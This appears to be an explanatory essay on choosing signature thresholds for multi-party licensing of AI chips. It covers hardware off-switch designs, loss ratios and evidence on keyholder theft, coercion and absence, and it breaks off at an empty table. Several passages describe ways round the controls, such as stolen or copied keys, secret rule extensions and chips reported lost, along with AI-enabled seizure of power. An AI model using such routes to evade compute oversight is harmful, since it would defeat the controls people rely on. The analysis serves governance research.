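# Choosing m and n for Multi-Party Licensing of AI Chips

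## How multi-party chip licensing works and the two ways it can fail

Multi-party chip licensing is a proposal for controlling who may use AI chips, the specialized processors on which developers train and run their largest AI models. Each chip would run only while it had a recent license, a signed permission that expires. A license would be valid only if several independent institutions, called keyholders, had signed it, each with its own secret key. Under an m-of-n threshold, any m of the n keyholders can issue a license together, but fewer than m cannot. The choice of m and n determines both how hard the system is to abuse and how easily it can stall.

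### How a chip checks a license

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. It would also keep a counter, the usage allowance, which stands at zero whenever the chip powers on. The chip therefore starts out locked, and unlocking it takes five steps:

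1. The block generates a random number, known as a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer.
2. If the authorizer approves, it signs that number with its private key and returns the signature. This is the license.
3. The block checks the signature against the authorizer's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
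5. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero the block stops working, and the parts of the chip that depend on it stop too.

A private key makes signatures and the matching public key can only check them, so a thief who dissects the chip finds nothing that would help to forge a license. The random number prevents reuse, because a signature on one nonce is not valid for the next. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version of the idea that, in its basic form, has no random number. The license is a small file that lists the chip, a serial number and a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which is just under six days at two billion cycles a second. He points out that an owner could stockpile these files and keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing them.

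If chips ran by default and stopped only when they received a "stop" message, their owner could block the message, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). Chips therefore have to stop when no new license arrives, whether someone withheld it or a connection failed. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that engineers have time to repair a broken connection, and satellite links or even couriers as a fallback. But in his design the allowance also returns to zero at every restart, so a data center that loses power would need new licenses as soon as the power came back, however much allowance it had left.

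To show that nonces would almost never repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day. No committee can review that many requests, so the authorizer would have to sign by machine, under a policy fixed beforehand. An attacker who took over that machine could obtain signatures without stealing the key.

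### Why one signature is not enough

Petrie wants the blocks to withstand a clandestine billion-dollar project, and ideally a state. An attacker with physical access would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the surrounding circuits, and repeat this on thousands of chips. These defenses protect against the chip's owner, but not against someone who can produce valid signatures. If there were only one authorizer, anyone who stole its private key could generate unlimited licenses and bypass the mechanism entirely. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. A government with the only key could also misuse it, by keeping its own chips running in breach of an agreement or shutting down a rival's data centers without anyone else's approval.

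To prevent theft, Petrie lists a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to use the keys. He pairs it with tamper-resistant key storage and separate keys for separate batches of chips. He recommends encrypted backups in several places to protect against destruction. These defenses conflict somewhat, because every backup is another copy that could be stolen. A threshold with m smaller than n eases the conflict, because the body can permanently lose a key and keep operating without a backup.

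With a 2-of-3 threshold and one keyholder in each of three countries, hackers who steal one key cannot unlock the chips. If a flood closes one keyholder's office, the other two can still sign, and nobody's work stops. The arrangement fails if hackers steal two keys and issue licenses themselves, or if two keyholders are absent and nobody can issue a license. One theft and one absence can also block licenses, because a hacker who controls one key can withhold its signature while a second keyholder is away, and the third cannot issue a license alone.

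The chip can enforce the rule by storing all three public keys and counting valid signatures. This makes m, n and the list of keyholders part of the hardware, and if the keys are wired in, as Petrie proposes, they would stay fixed for the chip's working life. Alternatively, the keyholders can use a threshold signature scheme, in which any two of them combine partial signatures into one ordinary signature. The chip then needs only one public key and the same circuit as for a single authorizer.

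### Wrongful and blocked licenses

A wrongful license is one that exists because an attacker controls at least m keys, whether through hacking, threats or bribes. A blocked license is a legitimate license that the body cannot issue because fewer than m keyholders will or can sign. With n keyholders, it takes n−m+1 absences or refusals to block everything, and any set of keyholders of that size is a blocking group. For a body of seven keyholders the possibilities are these:

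| Threshold | Keys an attacker needs for a wrongful license | Size of a blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-7 | 1 | 7 |
| 2-of-7 | 2 | 6 |
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6-of-7 | 6 | 2 |
| 7-of-7 | 7 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to eight, or n+1 in general. With n fixed, raising m makes a wrongful license harder to obtain but a legitimate one easier to block. This holds regardless of how often keyholders fail or whether they fail together. Moving from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 cannot create a new opportunity for theft, because an attacker who holds five keys also holds four. It cannot prevent a stoppage either, because whenever fewer than four keyholders are willing to sign, fewer than five are. Only a larger n can raise both numbers at once, but each added keyholder is one more institution to attack, pressure or wait for.

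The table also shows that the number of keys an attacker needs depends on their aim. At 5-of-7, an attacker needs five keys to run chips illicitly but only three to stop other people's chips from working.

Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the body's rules. If the rules forbid a dangerous training run and three keyholders refuse to sign a license for it, the system has worked. If the rules permit the run and the same three refuse in order to extract a trade concession, the system has failed, and the license counts as blocked. The chip stops in both cases, so a body can't count its blocked licenses unless it has written down when a license is due.

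### Who has proposed multi-party control

The proposals so far span nearly the whole table. In his 2024 design, Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each license in case one of their keys leaks, or that a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two-thirds, do so. He adds that the decision is not purely technical. His 2025 paper mentions a quorum as a defense but doesn't give m or n. It also leaves open who the authorizers would be, naming domestic regulators and members of an international agreement as candidates.

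Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part series of reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, a design that would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can verify or restrict what the chip does. In the first part, Petrie and colleagues say that such a device could require an operating license from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, recommend the any-one version as a guard against abuse of power, because if a license from any of several major states is enough, those states would all have to agree before anyone's chips could be shut off. In a seven-member body, this version is 1-of-7, which gives the best protection against blocked licenses and the worst against wrongful ones, since a single corrupt government could license whatever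 it liked.

Aarne and Petrie would require every approver, probably a major state or bloc, to sign any new set of rules built into the chips. Each set expires after a period such as three months, and chips that have not received a new one lock down. If extending the existing rules also required unanimity, any single approver could threaten to lock down the chips by refusing to sign, so a smaller fraction, such as a majority, may extend the rules already in force.

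They then consider how the fraction of approvers needed for an extension affects the outcome. If one approver can grant an extension alone, it might agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers. If an extension takes a majority and there are only three approvers, two of them can refuse together and make demands of the third. They also note the view that a veto is desirable because AI development affects everyone and should proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders. Setting different thresholds for different actions is useful in other settings too.

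Aarne and Petrie also consider a plain k-of-n vote among states (k is the same as m here). They doubt that a major state would accept it unless that state had enough votes to block a change alone. They put that number at n−k, but it should be n−k+1. If a change needs five of seven votes, the other five votes can pass it over the objection of a state with two, so that state needs three to block it.

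Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the most concrete proposal in *d/acc* (2025). He says he would support it if he became convinced that legal liability for AI harms was not enough. Industrial-scale AI hardware would include a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three out of three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

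Unlike Petrie's licenses, these signatures would apply to every device, so the three bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing all of them. Buterin values this because it makes exemptions, especially for militaries, hard to grant, but it also means that a single missing signature would stop every machine.

Buterin expects that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until it was used. That holds only if all three bodies sign reliably every week. If each independently missed one week in a hundred (an illustrative figure), at least one signature would be missing in about 3 percent of weeks, and the world's industrial AI hardware would stop by accident once or twice a year. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the same lapses would cause a stoppage about once in 64 years. But that rule would take away each body's power to stop the hardware alone, which the scheme needs to work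 as an emergency brake. Buterin does not discuss this choice or say why he settled on three.

None of these proposals derives m and n from the chance that keyholders fail. Petrie gives two-thirds only as a parenthetical example, and Petrie and colleagues list their options without choosing among them. Aarne and Petrie consider thresholds with some care, but in terms of bargaining power rather than probability. Elsewhere they calculate that testing one chip in a thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but nobody seems to have done the equivalent for keyholders.

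### Where hardware licensing stands in late 2026

American policy has moved toward finding chips rather than switching them off. In October 2025, US Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department urging anti-smuggling techniques in chip software and firmware. He cited the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls on the department to explore location verification for advanced AI hardware. Tavenner (2026) reported in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that policymakers increasingly saw location verification as a good way to detect smuggling. She cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

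The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. In that version, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits qualify. Its stated purpose is to show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, so a mechanism could meet the definition without the chip ever checking a license.

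Industry is moving the same way. Eastland reports that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, will require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to adopt software that can track where its processors are.

Current American export rules use the word "license" differently, to mean a legal permit to ship goods. In November 2026, the Commerce Department extended its license requirements to cover exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The chip does not check for one of these licenses, so it keeps working if the government revokes the permit.

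No group of institutions is publicly known to sign run-time licenses for AI chips, so there is no record of how often such keyholders lose keys, give in to pressure or fail to respond. Any estimate has to be based on the records of people who guard other kinds of keys.

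## Which actions need a threshold and what each mistake costs

Besides issuing licenses, the keyholders of a licensing body may have to change the rules that chips enforce, extend rules that are about to expire, shut chips down in an emergency, and replace one another. Wrongly approving some of these actions does far more damage than failing to approve them, while for others the reverse is true, so no single m suits them all.

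The loss ratio measures this difference by dividing the harm of a wrongful license by the harm of a blocked one. The same ratio can be calculated for any other action that needs signatures. At a ratio of 100, raising m is worthwhile if it blocks fewer than 100 extra licenses for each wrongful one it prevents. At a ratio of 0.01, it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 100 wrongful licenses for each extra one it blocks. The formula for choosing m multiplies the chance of a wrongful license by this ratio, then adds the chance of a blocked one.

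Chips could enforce several thresholds at once. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG series, suggests a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range.

### Changing the rules

Aarne and Petrie would require every approver to sign a rule change. They worry that under k-of-n voting, other states with a controlling share of the votes could pass a rule that throttles the kind of chip or AI model one state mainly uses. They might do this over a political quarrel, or to force a leading developer to share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block a rule change, which amounts to a veto if it casts them together.

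If approval must be unanimous, rules can only be as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. A larger group is more likely to include a very tolerant approver, and it takes longer to agree. But keeping the group small gives smaller states little reason to join, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could share one seat.

Repairs are the most dangerous rule changes to block. If one state finds a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, it could refuse to sign the update that would fix it, and so escape rules that still bind every other state. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this could deter key states from joining such an agreement. A lower threshold for repairs would help, but it is hard to write a test that lets a chip distinguish a repair from a new restriction. A test that checks whether a number has stayed within a range is much easier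 to write.

They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could stop one state from gathering too much power. States might accept this if they were unsure which of them would be overruled.

### Extending the rules already in force

Aarne and Petrie let a fraction of the approvers extend expiring rules so that no single approver can coerce the others by threatening a lockdown. The threat would be worst from an approver that had secretly removed the restrictions from its own chips, because its refusal to sign would disable only everyone else's.

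If extensions need a majority, two of three approvers can block them to extract concessions, or secretly extend the old rules for themselves. With seven approvers, either abuse takes four. Adding approvers makes majority extensions safer but slows unanimous rule changes.

Aarne and Petrie offer two other defenses against secret extensions. First, chips could prove remotely which version of the rules they are running and refuse to go back to an older one. But a government could claim that some chips were lost in transit and run them in a hidden data center. Second, each approver's private key could be kept inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this second defense to further research.

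Neither defense stops a state from waiting to install new rules until every other state has done so. During that wait, it is the only state that can still break them. Giving each set of rules a shorter lifetime limits the delay, but also gives the approvers less time to agree before the next lockdown.

A veto would make AI development depend on everyone's consent. Even if no one ever used it, it would give states that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. But it would also let an approver demand concessions unrelated to safety. Aarne and Petrie think a veto would be more workable if it applied only to research chips and left deployed systems running.

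### Renewing licenses and shutting chips down

Aarne and Petrie prefer letting any one state issue routine licenses, which guards against politically motivated shutdowns but is weak against smuggling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes withholding expiring licenses from diverted chips, but under this rule a government could report its chips missing and then license them itself.

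Proving that nobody has licensed the missing chips is also harder at a low threshold. A license proves that someone signed it, but proving that a keyholder has not signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. At 1-of-7, all seven keyholders would have to provide this proof. At 5-of-7, proof from any three would be enough, because the other four could not have issued a license alone.

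The body cannot choose its shutdown threshold separately from its renewal threshold, because it shuts a chip down by refusing to renew its license. If renewal needs m of n keyholders, blocking it takes n−m+1. With seven keyholders, requiring five for a shutdown means requiring three for renewal, and letting any one keyholder stop the chips means requiring all seven for renewal. A shutdown takes effect only as existing licenses run out, which could take days or months.

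American lawmakers have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. It would create a 1-of-1 rule for shutdown. The department would enforce its orders with fines of up to $20 million a day, so a developer willing to pay could keep its system running. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A mistaken order could therefore stop a large model that a hospital rents, but not the hospital's own small model.

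The fear of being switched off can also drive buyers away from governed chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an observation by the researcher Lennart Heim that a remote off-switch could discourage even allied countries from using them. *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the bill's critics by its US supporters, stresses that the bill forbids kill switches. Buyers who expect blocked licenses may choose chips that don't need a license, which the body could not control.

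### Replacing a keyholder

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an update can also change who approves later updates and how many signatures each kind needs. This makes replacing a keyholder the most dangerous action on the list, because a keyholder's veto is no stronger than the rule for replacing that keyholder. If rule changes need all seven keyholders but replacements need only four, four keyholders could replace the other three with allies and then pass any rule unanimously.

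Requiring all seven signatures for a replacement does not work either. If a keyholder's only key is destroyed, that keyholder cannot sign to approve a new one, and the body can never change its rules again. A 6-of-7 rule would let the body recover from one lost key, but any six keyholders could evict the seventh. The body would also have to replace the lost key quickly, because losing a second would leave only five.

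If the chips check a single public key, the body could give a new member a share of the matching private key without changing the chips. But the old shares would still work together, so any m former shareholders who kept theirs could sign.

### Making a blocked license cheaper

When its license or rules expire, a chip could fall back to a restricted mode instead of shutting down completely. The flexHEG reports call this mode a baseline ruleset, and Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights. It could allow any computation on a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside world, as well as specific workloads that authorities had already signed as safe, such as running a vetted model or a common simulation. Allowing small amounts of computing adds little risk, because malicious actors can nearly always get that much anyway.

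Under this arrangement, most chips that only run finished models might need no license, and owners would apply for one only to develop new models. A missed renewal would then interrupt research but not most everyday services. Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline could make separate extensions unnecessary. It might also make k-of-n voting easier to accept, since an outvoted state could fall back to the baseline. But they doubt major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

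The baseline must be permanent to offer any protection, but permanence is also its main weakness. If the baseline contained a bug, the authorities could not force anyone to install a fix. A model they had approved forever might later turn out to be dangerous. Deciding how much to allow is also hard, because a generous baseline leaves little to govern and a very strict one is hardly different from a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie expect it to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

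Slowing chips down is another option. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for continuous control instead of a complete shutdown, since not every threat requires a shutdown and it would disrupt other work on the same system.

### Setting the ratio: two opposed cases

To set a loss ratio, the body has to describe one mistake of each kind, including how many chips it affects and how long it lasts. It then has to estimate the average harm from each mistake, not the worst case. No chip license has ever been forged or blocked, so the dollar figures below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

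The first example is a large research cluster that needs a new license each week. A faction that obtains a wrongful license could use the cluster to build AI systems that help it seize power. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls those systems in effect controls the country. Suppose a seizure of power would do $10 trillion of harm and one wrongful license has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to it, for an average harm of $10 billion. If a blocked license leaves the cluster idle for a week at a cost of $50 million, the loss ratio is 200. But the ratio depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000 chance, and nobody knows the real figure. At 1 in 100 the ratio would be 2,000, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be 2.

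In an ordinary data center where hospitals run software that reads scans, a wrongful license gives an attacker a week of computing that it could have rented elsewhere, with perhaps $1 million of harm. A blocked license delays treatment, and some patients may die. If that harm comes to $100 million, the loss ratio is 0.01. A baseline that let approved hospital software keep running might reduce the harm from a blocked license to $1 million, which would raise the ratio to 1.

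A faction could also seize power by blocking licenses. At 5-of-7, three keyholders could refuse to renew the licenses of a rival's clusters while their allies' clusters kept running on longer licenses. If this were as likely as a wrongful license to lead to a seizure of power, both mistakes would cost $10 billion, and the ratio for the research cluster would be 1 instead of 200. If keyholders are also as likely to be compromised as to refuse, that ratio favors 4-of-7, where either attack needs four keyholders. The risk of a coup therefore doesn't justify a high threshold by itself.

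One partial defense is to hide who is asking. Petrie and colleagues suggest making requests for location checks anonymous, so that a server cannot single out one device. This might also work for licenses, but a faction could still refuse to answer anyone who did not identify themselves.

The table applies the same method to other actions. A deliberate shutdown has no row because the renewal threshold already determines how many keyholders are needed to cause one.

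| Action | Assumed harm if wrongful | Assumed harm if blocked | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a keyholder | Attackers control every later action: $1 trillion | One seat stays empty for three months: $100 million | 10,000 |
| Renewing a large research cluster's license | Possible seizure of power: $10 billion | Cluster stands idle for a week: $50 million | 200 |
| Changing the rules | A rule throttles one state's chips for a year: $200 billion | Old rules last three more months: $2 billion | 100 |
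| Extending the current rules | One state secretly uses old rules for three months: $2 billion | Every chip locks for a week: $10 billion | 0.2 |
| Renewing an ordinary data center's license | Attacker gets a week of cheap computing: $1 million | Hospitals lose software for a week: $100 million | 0.01 |

Aarne and Petrie require every approver for a rule change, a fraction of them for an extension and any one state for a license. That order matches the ratios for rule changes, extensions and ordinary data centers, but the large cluster doesn't fit. Its ratio is 200, so letting any one state license it looks reckless, unless the greater danger is that states will switch off one another's chips.

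The figure for extensions is especially uncertain because a secret extension might restart an arms race. Aarne and Petrie model two blocs for which keeping an agreement is worth 1 each, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and the bloc that cheats first has a 74 percent chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, that bloc can expect about 1.0, the same as if it had kept the agreement. The other bloc can expect 0.35, so together they lose 0.65. If each bloc lost 0.1 percent of the agreement's value in a week's lockdown, or 0.002 in total, the loss ratio would be about 325 instead of 0.2.

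The two blocs would also calculate different ratios. The cheating bloc loses nothing from the wrongful extension, so its ratio is about zero, while the other bloc's is about 650. They would find it easier to agree on one number before either knew which position it would be in.

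## Estimating how often keyholders are corrupted, coerced, hacked or absent

Choosing m and n requires a loss ratio and, for each keyholder, two probabilities. The compromise probability, p, is the chance that an attacker can use the keyholder's signature at the time of a signing. The unavailability probability, q, is the chance that the keyholder does not sign a legitimate license when asked. A licensing body could measure much of q within its first year or two. It has far less evidence about p, and recent advances in AI hacking may have made that evidence out of date.

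### Four states of a key

Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, studied how many keys the owner of a cryptocurrency account should keep, and which combinations of them should be enough to move the money. A licensing body has nearly the same problem. A thief with enough keys can spend the money, and an owner who has lost too many keys cannot. Eyal puts each key in one of four states, according to who can use it:

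| State | Who can get a signature | What it looks like in a licensing body | Counts toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Only the body | The keyholder signs what the rules allow and nothing else | Neither |
| Lost | Nobody | The key is destroyed, the office is closed, or the keyholder refuses to sign a license that is due | q |
| Leaked | The body and the attacker | Hackers secretly use the key while the keyholder goes on signing as usual | p |
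| Stolen | Only the attacker | A bribed or coerced keyholder signs for the attacker and refuses everyone else | p and q |

So p is the chance that a key is leaked or stolen, and q is the chance that it is lost or stolen. If a key has a 3 percent chance of being leaked, 4 percent of being lost and 1 percent of being stolen, then p is 4 percent and q is 5 percent. The remaining 92 percent is the chance that the key is safe.

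In Eyal's setting, a lost cryptocurrency key is usually gone for good, but in licensing an absent keyholder normally comes back. Licensing also differs in that coercion can put a key in any of the three bad states. A government might order a keyholder to block a rival's licenses without issuing any of its own, which makes the key lost for the rival. Or it might demand a few secret licenses and let the keyholder otherwise operate normally, which makes the key leaked. To classify a case, the body has to know what the keyholder signed and refused to sign, not only that someone pressured it.

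Eyal also counts failures differently from the way a licensing body might. For a 2-of-3 rule in which each key has a 5 percent chance of being lost and a 5 percent chance of being leaked, he finds a 1.45 percent chance of failure. If each key instead has a 5 percent chance of being stolen and no other fault, the figure is 0.73 percent, although p and q are 5 percent in both cases. The second figure is lower because a thief who steals two keys takes the money and locks out the owner at once, which Eyal counts as one failure. A licensing body would suffer two separate harms, wrongful licenses and blocked ones. If it adds the chances of both, it gets 1.45 percent in either case, so it needs to know only p and q.

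### From yearly rates to the chance at a signing

Most records count events per year, but p and q are probabilities at a single moment. Multiplying the yearly rate by the average length of the event in years converts one to the other. If hackers break into a keyholder in 3 percent of years and keep their access for three months, they can use its signature about 0.75 percent of the time. A keyholder whose office closes unexpectedly for 15 days a year is absent about 4 percent of the time.

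How long a break-in lasts depends on what the hackers took. If the key sits in tamper-resistant hardware, they can use it only while they control the machine that sends it requests, and the keyholder can end the attack by cleaning that machine. If they copied the key, the copy works until chips stop accepting it. A keyholder that discovers the theft should stop signing, but the copy still works, so this only moves the key from leaked to stolen. On chips with the public keys wired in permanently, as Petrie proposes, a copied key works for the life of the chip. If a key has a 3 percent chance of being copied each year, there is a 14 percent chance that someone else has a working copy after five years.

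Precautions against one fault often make another more likely. Eyal gives the example of a PIN on a signing device, which makes the key harder for a thief to use and easier for the owner to lose. A keyholder that requires three internal approvals before each signature will probably have a lower p and a higher q.

### What evidence exists on corruption, coercion and hacking

Eyal illustrates his model with assumed fault rates such as 1, 2 and 3 percent, and says that user studies to measure key faults are "critically missing". He also sees the frequency of wallet failures as a sign that owners commonly underestimate their own risk, which is a reason not to rely on keyholders to assess theirs.

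Espionage is one possible comparison for corruption. Researchers at the US Defense Department have listed roughly 200 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. About four million Americans hold security clearances, so the yearly rate of known spying is roughly one case per million clearance holders.

That is surely too low for a keyholder. It leaves out spies nobody caught, and most of the four million never received an offer from a foreign service. A keyholder who can help to license a billion-dollar cluster would receive one. The share of people who accept when someone tries to recruit them would be more useful, but there is no public count of those who refuse. An institution also has several employees who could misuse its key, and each adds to the risk.

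The number of coercion cases is unknown because governments often keep their demands secret. In 2013 a US court fined the owner of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, $5,000 a day until he handed over its private key. He gave in within days and closed the service. The public learned the details only after the court unsealed the records. Unlike Lavabit, a licensing body could have keyholders in several countries, but each could face a similar order from its own courts.

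Hacking has a longer public record, but it still doesn't give a rate. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read officials' email. A 2024 government review found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Cases like this show that well-funded organizations lose control of signing keys, sometimes without noticing. To estimate a rate from them, a licensing body would need to know how many comparable keys exist and how long their owners have guarded them, and nobody publishes that. Data on cryptocurrency thefts has the same gap, because the news covers the thefts but not the keys that stay safe.

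A licensing body could produce some of the missing data by paying security testers to attack its keyholders. If the testers succeeded in 3 of 20 serious attempts, that would suggest a 15 percent chance of success per attempt. The body would still have to guess how many serious attempts to expect each year, and testers cannot offer real bribes or make real threats.

### Absence in practice

There is better evidence on absence, because a missing signature is hard to hide. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, could not count the votes in its 2025 election because one of three trustees irretrievably lost his share of the key for decrypting the result. The IACR had used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots, and had required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to read people's votes or fix the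 outcome. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) quotes the association's announcement.

The trustee was Moti Yung, an eminent cryptographer (Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association decided to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 threshold. Turner reported for the technology site Digit that Yung resigned as trustee and that the association replaced him and promised clearer written procedures. The new threshold tolerates one lost key, but it also lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was designed to prevent. heise online remarked in *WTF* that the association's members seem to have feared collusion much more than locking themselves out.

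The rate of key loss implied by this case depends on how many elections went well. The association stopped using paper ballots after 2008. If it held one online election a year from 2010 to 2025, with three trustees each time, then one trustee in 48 lost a key, or about 2 percent. With only one event, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 11 percent. Two percent is probably too high for trustees in general, since the case drew attention only because the election failed. Weekly licensing would expose a lost key within days, whereas the association discovered the loss only when it tried to count the votes.

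There is a longer record for the internet's root key, which authenticates the top level of the system that translates website names into network addresses. IANA, which manages the key, normally uses it at a ceremony every three months. At least three volunteers, called trusted community representatives, must take part. The representatives come from around the world, and each has a key to a deposit box that holds part of what the ceremony requires.

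In February 2020, a day before the 40th root key signing ceremony in California, staff doing routine maintenance found a faulty security mechanism that cut off access to one safe, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). IANA considered moving the ceremony to its complete replica facility in Virginia, according to Davies's *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). Instead, a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). IANA postponed the ceremony by about three days. No keyholder had lost a key or refused to come, but the broken lock, which was there to lower p, raised q for all of them at once.

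The pandemic then disrupted the April ceremony. Some representatives withdrew for personal reasons or because of government or company restrictions, and others could not get flights. Davies (2020) explained in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that IANA no longer had much confidence that enough would attend. Its options included having three representatives send in their keys beforehand and drilling open their deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a network operators' mailing list that using the credentials without their holders present would destroy confidence in the whole arrangement.

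IANA held the ceremony on schedule. Four representatives sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The ceremony covered nine months instead of the usual three because nobody knew when the next normal one could take place.

Both measures reduced the risk of a missed signing but increased the risk of misuse. IANA staff temporarily held enough keys to meet the quorum, although representatives could still watch by video. A licensing body that did the same would keep chips running through a pandemic, but one organization could then issue a wrongful license without corrupting any keyholder. Issuing nine months of licenses in advance would also leave the body unable to shut those chips down during that time.

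At least two of the first 41 ceremonies therefore departed from the plan, or about 5 percent, although neither caused a known interruption. This rate is not an estimate of q for one keyholder, because the first disruption was an equipment fault. Attendance lists don't give q either, because the organizers never need all the representatives to attend, and someone missing from a list may have had no reason to come. The ceremonies also had weeks of slack. A three-day repair would be an inconvenience if a chip's license had a month left, but it would leave the chip unlicensed if the license expired in two days.

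### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the seven-member body has operated for ten years and no attacker has ever used one of its keys. That makes 70 keyholder-years without a compromise, but the body should not set the rate at zero. If the true rate were 1 percent a year for each keyholder, the chance of 70 clean keyholder-years would be 0.99^70, or 49 percent, so the body could learn little from its record about whether the rate was 1 percent or much lower.

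If the true yearly rate were about 4.2 percent, the chance of 70 keyholder-years passing without an incident would be 5 percent. By convention, 4.2 percent is therefore the 95 percent upper limit on the rate. For N keyholder-years without an incident, the limit is the yearly rate r that solves (1−r)^N = 0.05. When N is large, r is close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 70 keyholder-years, this shortcut gives 4.3 percent a year.

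Seven keyholders would need about 43 years without an incident to bring the limit below 1 percent, and more than 400 years to bring it below 0.1 percent. A body that claims a rate of one in a thousand therefore needs more evidence than its own record. It could combine its record with those of similar institutions, such as the certificate authorities that vouch for websites, but it would have to argue that attackers try equally hard against both.

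The limit is a pessimistic value, not a best guess. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb that adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, gives 1 in 72, or 1.4 percent a year. With so little data, the choice of rule changes the estimate by a factor of about three.

The 3/N calculation also assumes that the body would notice every compromise. If it would discover only half of them, 70 clean keyholder-years count as only 35, and the limit doubles to 8.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that keyholders fail independently. If a flaw in one supplier's product would expose all seven, ten years provide closer to ten observations than 70, and the limit for such a flaw is about 26 percent a year.

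### Asking experts

When there are too few past events to estimate a rate from, engineers and risk analysts often use structured expert judgment, which tests the experts before relying on them. In mathematician Roger Cooke's widely used version, each expert gives three numbers for every quantity: a low value with a 5 percent chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5 percent chance of being too low. The organizers include perhaps ten test questions whose answers they know or will soon learn.

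A good expert's ranges should contain the true answer about nine times in ten. An expert whose ranges contain it only four times in ten is overconfident, so the organizers give that expert's other answers little weight. Among experts who do well on this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight, because very wide ranges are nearly always right but not very informative. The organizers then combine the weighted answers into one range for each unknown quantity.

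Cooke and his colleagues have compared many such panels, with more than 500 experts in total. Combinations weighted by each expert's test performance were generally closer to the true values than simple averages, and the differences between experts were too large to be luck. This good record comes from questions whose answers could be checked. Skill at estimating how many bank employees will click on a fake email may not carry over to estimating whether a foreign ministry can bribe a keyholder, and nobody can check the bribery estimate until a bribe comes to light.

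Experts estimate more accurately when they can break a question into parts. For hacking, a panel could estimate the number of serious attempts each year, the chance that one succeeds, and the time the keyholder would take to detect a breach. The body could replace the second estimate with results from security testers and the third with results from drills.

For the seven-member body, suppose a panel arrived at these values for each keyholder. They are illustrative, and only some of them could ever be checked:

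| Cause | Assumed frequency | How long it lasts | State | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
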